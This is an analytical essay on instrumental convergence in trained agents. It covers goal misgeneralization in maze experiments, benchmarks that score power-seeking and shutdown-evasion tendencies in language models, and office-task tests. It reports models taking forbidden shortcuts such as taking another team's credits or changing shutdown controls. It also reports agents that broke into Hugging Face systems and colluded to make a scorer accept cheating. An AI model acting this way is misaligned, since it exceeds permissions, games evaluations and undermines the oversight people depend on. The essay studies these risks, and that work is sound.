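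Their theorem is about shutdown, but we can also work out the compatible set for a doorway. Suppose the robot trains in the left room with D shut and learns to settle at L3. Every compatible goal ranks L3 above the other left-hand positions and can assign any rewards to the rest of the house. If the rewards are independent uniform draws and γ is 1, then once the door is open, the best position is at or beyond D for 5 of every 9 compatible goals, the same fraction as without training.

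If the door was open during training and the robot still settled at L3, no goal compatible with its behaviour takes it through the door. A goal that ranked R3 above L3 would have made crossing optimal, so it doesn't fit the robot's behaviour, even though the robot never visited R3. The third step of the proof, which lets rewards for unseen states vary freely, therefore seems to need those states to have been out of reach in training, not just unvisited. A real robot might also have stayed at L3 only because it never found the door, in which case its behaviour would be weak evidence about its goal.

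### The choice of goal distribution

From L2, the same doorway matters for 56%, 84% or none of the goals, depending on which goals are counted. If a robot crosses it on one training task in a hundred, the figure is 1%. Turner acknowledges this difficulty in his post, using the waiting game as an example. If only candy earned a reward, more goals would favour taking it at once. He also didn't expect realistic tasks to have independent rewards. The later theorems replace the assumption of independent rewards with the equal-weight count over permutations.

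Counting all reward functions equally makes sense when we know nothing about how an agent was trained. Knowing the training tasks lets us make better predictions, at least for situations like those in training. In the doorway example, we can look at how often the tasks lead to the other room. In unfamiliar situations, the tasks may be consistent with several goals, as in CoinRun. Krakovna and Kramar's approach is a reasonable start there, although training won't necessarily pick among those goals at random.

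Training need not make power-seeking goals rarer, either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that it could reinforce them. A capable system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise misconduct, and the high reward it earned would strengthen the goals behind that behaviour. The argument assumes that the system already has such goals and understands its situation. It doesn't apply to a robot learning to go through a doorway, because no supervisor is deciding whether to trust the robot.

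In a comment reviewing Turner's post, John Wentworth suggested looking for convergence in the structure of the world before counting goals. In a real-time strategy game, the long-run state depends mostly on a few resource counts, so players who want to control anything far in the future compete for those resources. He thinks instrumental convergence depends on this kind of structure, in which distant things respond to only a few nearby variables, and he notes that one can describe it without mentioning agents.

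That makes it the closest thing in this debate to a bottleneck search, which also works from the map. In the house, the robot can affect things in the right room only by passing D. But Wentworth's account also applies only to agents trying to control something far away, so it doesn't cover a robot trained to stay at L3.

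## What trained agents have done with intermediate goals

Researchers can observe whether a trained agent pursues an intermediate goal and whether it keeps doing so after the goal stops being useful. The standard example is a maze game with keys and chests.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues adapted a video game in which an agent picks up keys and spends one on each chest it opens. The agent earns a reward for every chest and nothing for a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

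In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detours earned no reward and delayed the remaining rewards. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They saw this in several training runs but don't report how often it happened. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes.

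Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In one maze experiment, the agent could still find its way around but used this skill to reach things that no longer helped.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a second case, in which an agent collects apples in a grid with monsters. The agent can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both itself and the shield. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples in longer episodes than one trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met situations with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents. Shields are closer than keys to the goals on Omohundro's list because they help an agent survive.

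### How a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy together with a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Once the agent has opened some chests, the critic can learn that holding a key predicts a reward. Picking up a key then raises the estimate, and the algorithm strengthens the actions that led to the key before the agent uses the key to open a chest. This is the right lesson in the training mazes, which had a chest for every key, but training there could not teach the agent whether keys are always valuable or only while chests remain.

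This account follows from how the algorithm works, but Langosco and colleagues didn't test it in this game. They suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys are less sparse than rewards. They examined the critic in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level in training. The critic assigned high values to the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned something different. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, past the place with the highest value. So an agent may head for a waypoint to which its critic doesn't assign an especially high value.

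Training may also do little to remove the habit, because the loss from fetching a useless key can be very small. In the locked version of the nine-state world, with the robot at L2, the key at L4 and the goal at R3, the best route fetches the key and takes five moves, which is worth 0.656 with γ at 0.9. The figures for this world are original calculations. If the door is open, the direct route is worth 0.729, so a robot that still fetches the key loses 10% of its return. With γ at 0.999, the value Langosco and colleagues used, it loses only 0.1%. If the door is open in one training episode in a hundred, the average loss at a γ of 0.9 is about 0.0007, which noise in training could easily hide.

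Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a theorem. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the substitute goal could do badly there by the true one. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scale the rewards so that the return in every level is between 0 and 1.
2. An agent that pursues the substitute goal does as well as possible in every level that isn't distinguishing.
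3. In a distinguishing level, it can lose at most 1.
4. If a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, its average loss is at most α.
5. Training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore produce this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. To see when it happens, they built a grid version of keys and chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With a standard method that draws levels from a fixed mix, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In a different maze game, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

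A better method is to look for the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. A robot that always fetches the key has no regret when the door is locked and a regret of 0.073 when it is open, so a search for high regret would keep giving it open doors. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret, to within ε, stays within ε of the best return under any mix of the available levels. In experiments, their strongest method avoided the problem even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, provided it knew the best possible return in each level. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own record, it did worse at keys and chests than the standard method. The agent had seldom earned a high return in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible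 return there.

### Would a language model hoard keys?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also supports his view that broadly trained systems would avoid the key collector's mistake with an answer from GPT-4o. He asked it whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewards only opened chests.

The maze experiments only partly support him. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on 100,000 different levels and still learned the wrong goal, because none of those levels had more keys than chests. Varied training helps only if it includes cases where the waypoint is useless. Unlike the maze agent, GPT-4o can recognise the mistake when someone describes it, but its answer is again about a hypothetical case.

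### Scoring what models write

Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deceiving people. In one scenario, the model helps organise a climate conference that influential sceptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks it to describe its plan, including steps that people might not notice at once. In another, the model reports on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it.

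The model writes one response to each scenario, and a second language model judges each response. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) uses a version in which the judge scores each response from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question. The model's rate is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, with a short instruction added to every scenario. One instruction told the model to prioritise completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other required openness and compliance with human overrides. The rate for the 30-billion-parameter instruction-following model was 81.7% with the first instruction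 and 2.8% with the second. The rate changed less in models that had not been trained to follow instructions, from 60.0% to 25.4% at the same size. The benchmark therefore measures in large part how well a model follows instructions, and some of the original scenarios already hint at the behaviour they test for.

A response also has no consequences, because the model is generating text about how it would respond to a shutdown that won't happen, in a system it can't affect. Whatever the answers are, they are the same kind of evidence as Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o.

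### One model through its training

Alparslan and colleagues used the benchmark to follow a single open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through training. Its developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages. The study starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. The team tested 16 checkpoints on the same 76 scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge.

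| Checkpoint | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference optimization | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour, since the rate rises early and then falls below where it started. The evidence for the rise is weak. Most of the rise came from preference optimization, before any reinforcement learning, and the peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint whose 95% interval, 34% to 58%, includes the rate just before reinforcement learning began.

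The fall is clearer. Between the first checkpoint and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental behaviour and 3 started to. If the training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The paper's own tests give a similar result, although its abstract and main text report slightly different p-values. In a larger model of the same family, the number of scenarios producing this behaviour also fell, from 27 to 17, between the same two stages.

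All of this depends on GPT-4o's judgments. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and the two judges agreed on 68.75% of them. The researchers call this moderate agreement and warn against reading too much into the absolute rates, but the problem looks more serious. GPT-4o flagged no instrumental behaviour in 68.3% of responses, so the judges would have agreed almost as often if Gemini had flagged nothing at all. At the first and last checkpoints, the average gap between the judges' scores exactly equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had scored every response zero. So Gemini probably flagged almost nothing, and its agreement with GPT-4o rises at the end only because GPT-4o flags less. This comparison is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

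The study's cap on response length might also explain the pattern, since a reasoning model whose answers grew longer during training might reach the cap before it stated a plan. Alparslan and colleagues did check whether the tone of the prompts explained the pattern, and found that it accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores.

If the fall is real, it fits the earlier prediction that learners adopt the intermediate goals their training tasks need. Avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources does little to help a model solve a maths problem, and Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point. But they also note that the model may only have become less likely to write such reasoning down. Maths and coding exercises are also a poor test of the general claim about reinforcement learning, because few instrumental goals are useful in them. Training on long tasks with tools, budgets and permissions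 could have a different effect.

### Scoring what models do

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office-style tasks in a simulated computer environment. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval or changing the controls that would shut a machine down. After each run, a program checked the state of the system to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

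They also varied the conditions, with 210 runs in each. The last two counts in this table follow from the differences they report:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Times taken |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted, useless | Works | 1 |

The last two rows come closest to a test of Thorstad's claim. An agent that valued budget transfers or control over shutdown for their own sake would have some reason to take them even when they didn't help with the task, as the maze agent took surplus keys. The models almost never did. This supports his view, though only for these tasks and models, and nobody had trained the models on tasks where the shortcut always helped.

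The first two rows resemble the house with two doors. When the official procedure works, the shortcut is one of two ways to finish, and the models rarely use it. When the procedure is blocked, the shortcut is often the only way to finish, and they use it nine times as often. They still didn't use it in 173 of 210 runs, so most of them didn't pursue it as a goal even when it was necessary. In one case, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team. GPT-5.5, with the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

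The behaviour also varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of 86 cases and found that in 83 the model took a shortcut aimed at the task. In 74 of these, it had tried the official procedure first, which suggests that it was improvising. The researchers caution that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's motives, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

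### Access as a step towards a score

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June on how agents behave in less controlled settings. It put little weight on benchmarks of this kind. It found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

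The following month, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had worked together to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the inquiry concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, so they sought access and information as steps towards their task.

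This looks more like a plan made on the spot than a learned waypoint. The access was useful because of one particular scorer, and there is no sign that the agents sought it for any other purpose. But the plan could come from a more general habit. If finding out how a task is graded helped in many training tasks, an agent might learn to look for the grader in new tasks, much as the maze agent looked for keys. Evidence about one incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR has asked companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

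### What carries over to hierarchical learners

The maze agents were single networks that chose one move at a time, and the language models wrote text or issued commands. None of these agents learned options from bottlenecks, so the evidence applies to hierarchical learners only by analogy.

The analogy is close in that a bottleneck option's artificial reward makes the agent seek the waypoint for its own sake while the option runs. But a hierarchical agent would hoard keys only if its higher-level policy kept choosing the key-fetching option after the chests had run out. It could learn to do that the same way the maze agent did, because that choice always led to reward in training.

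Mazes with keys and chests could directly test whether a hierarchical agent collects keys it can't use and how easily it stops. Researchers could give the agent one option for fetching a key and another for opening a chest, train its higher-level policy where chests are plentiful, and then count how often it fetches useless keys. They could then retrain only the higher-level policy on a few mazes with surplus keys. If the hoarding stopped quickly, the hierarchical agent would have an advantage over the plain network, since it could drop a useless subgoal without relearning how to move around the maze.
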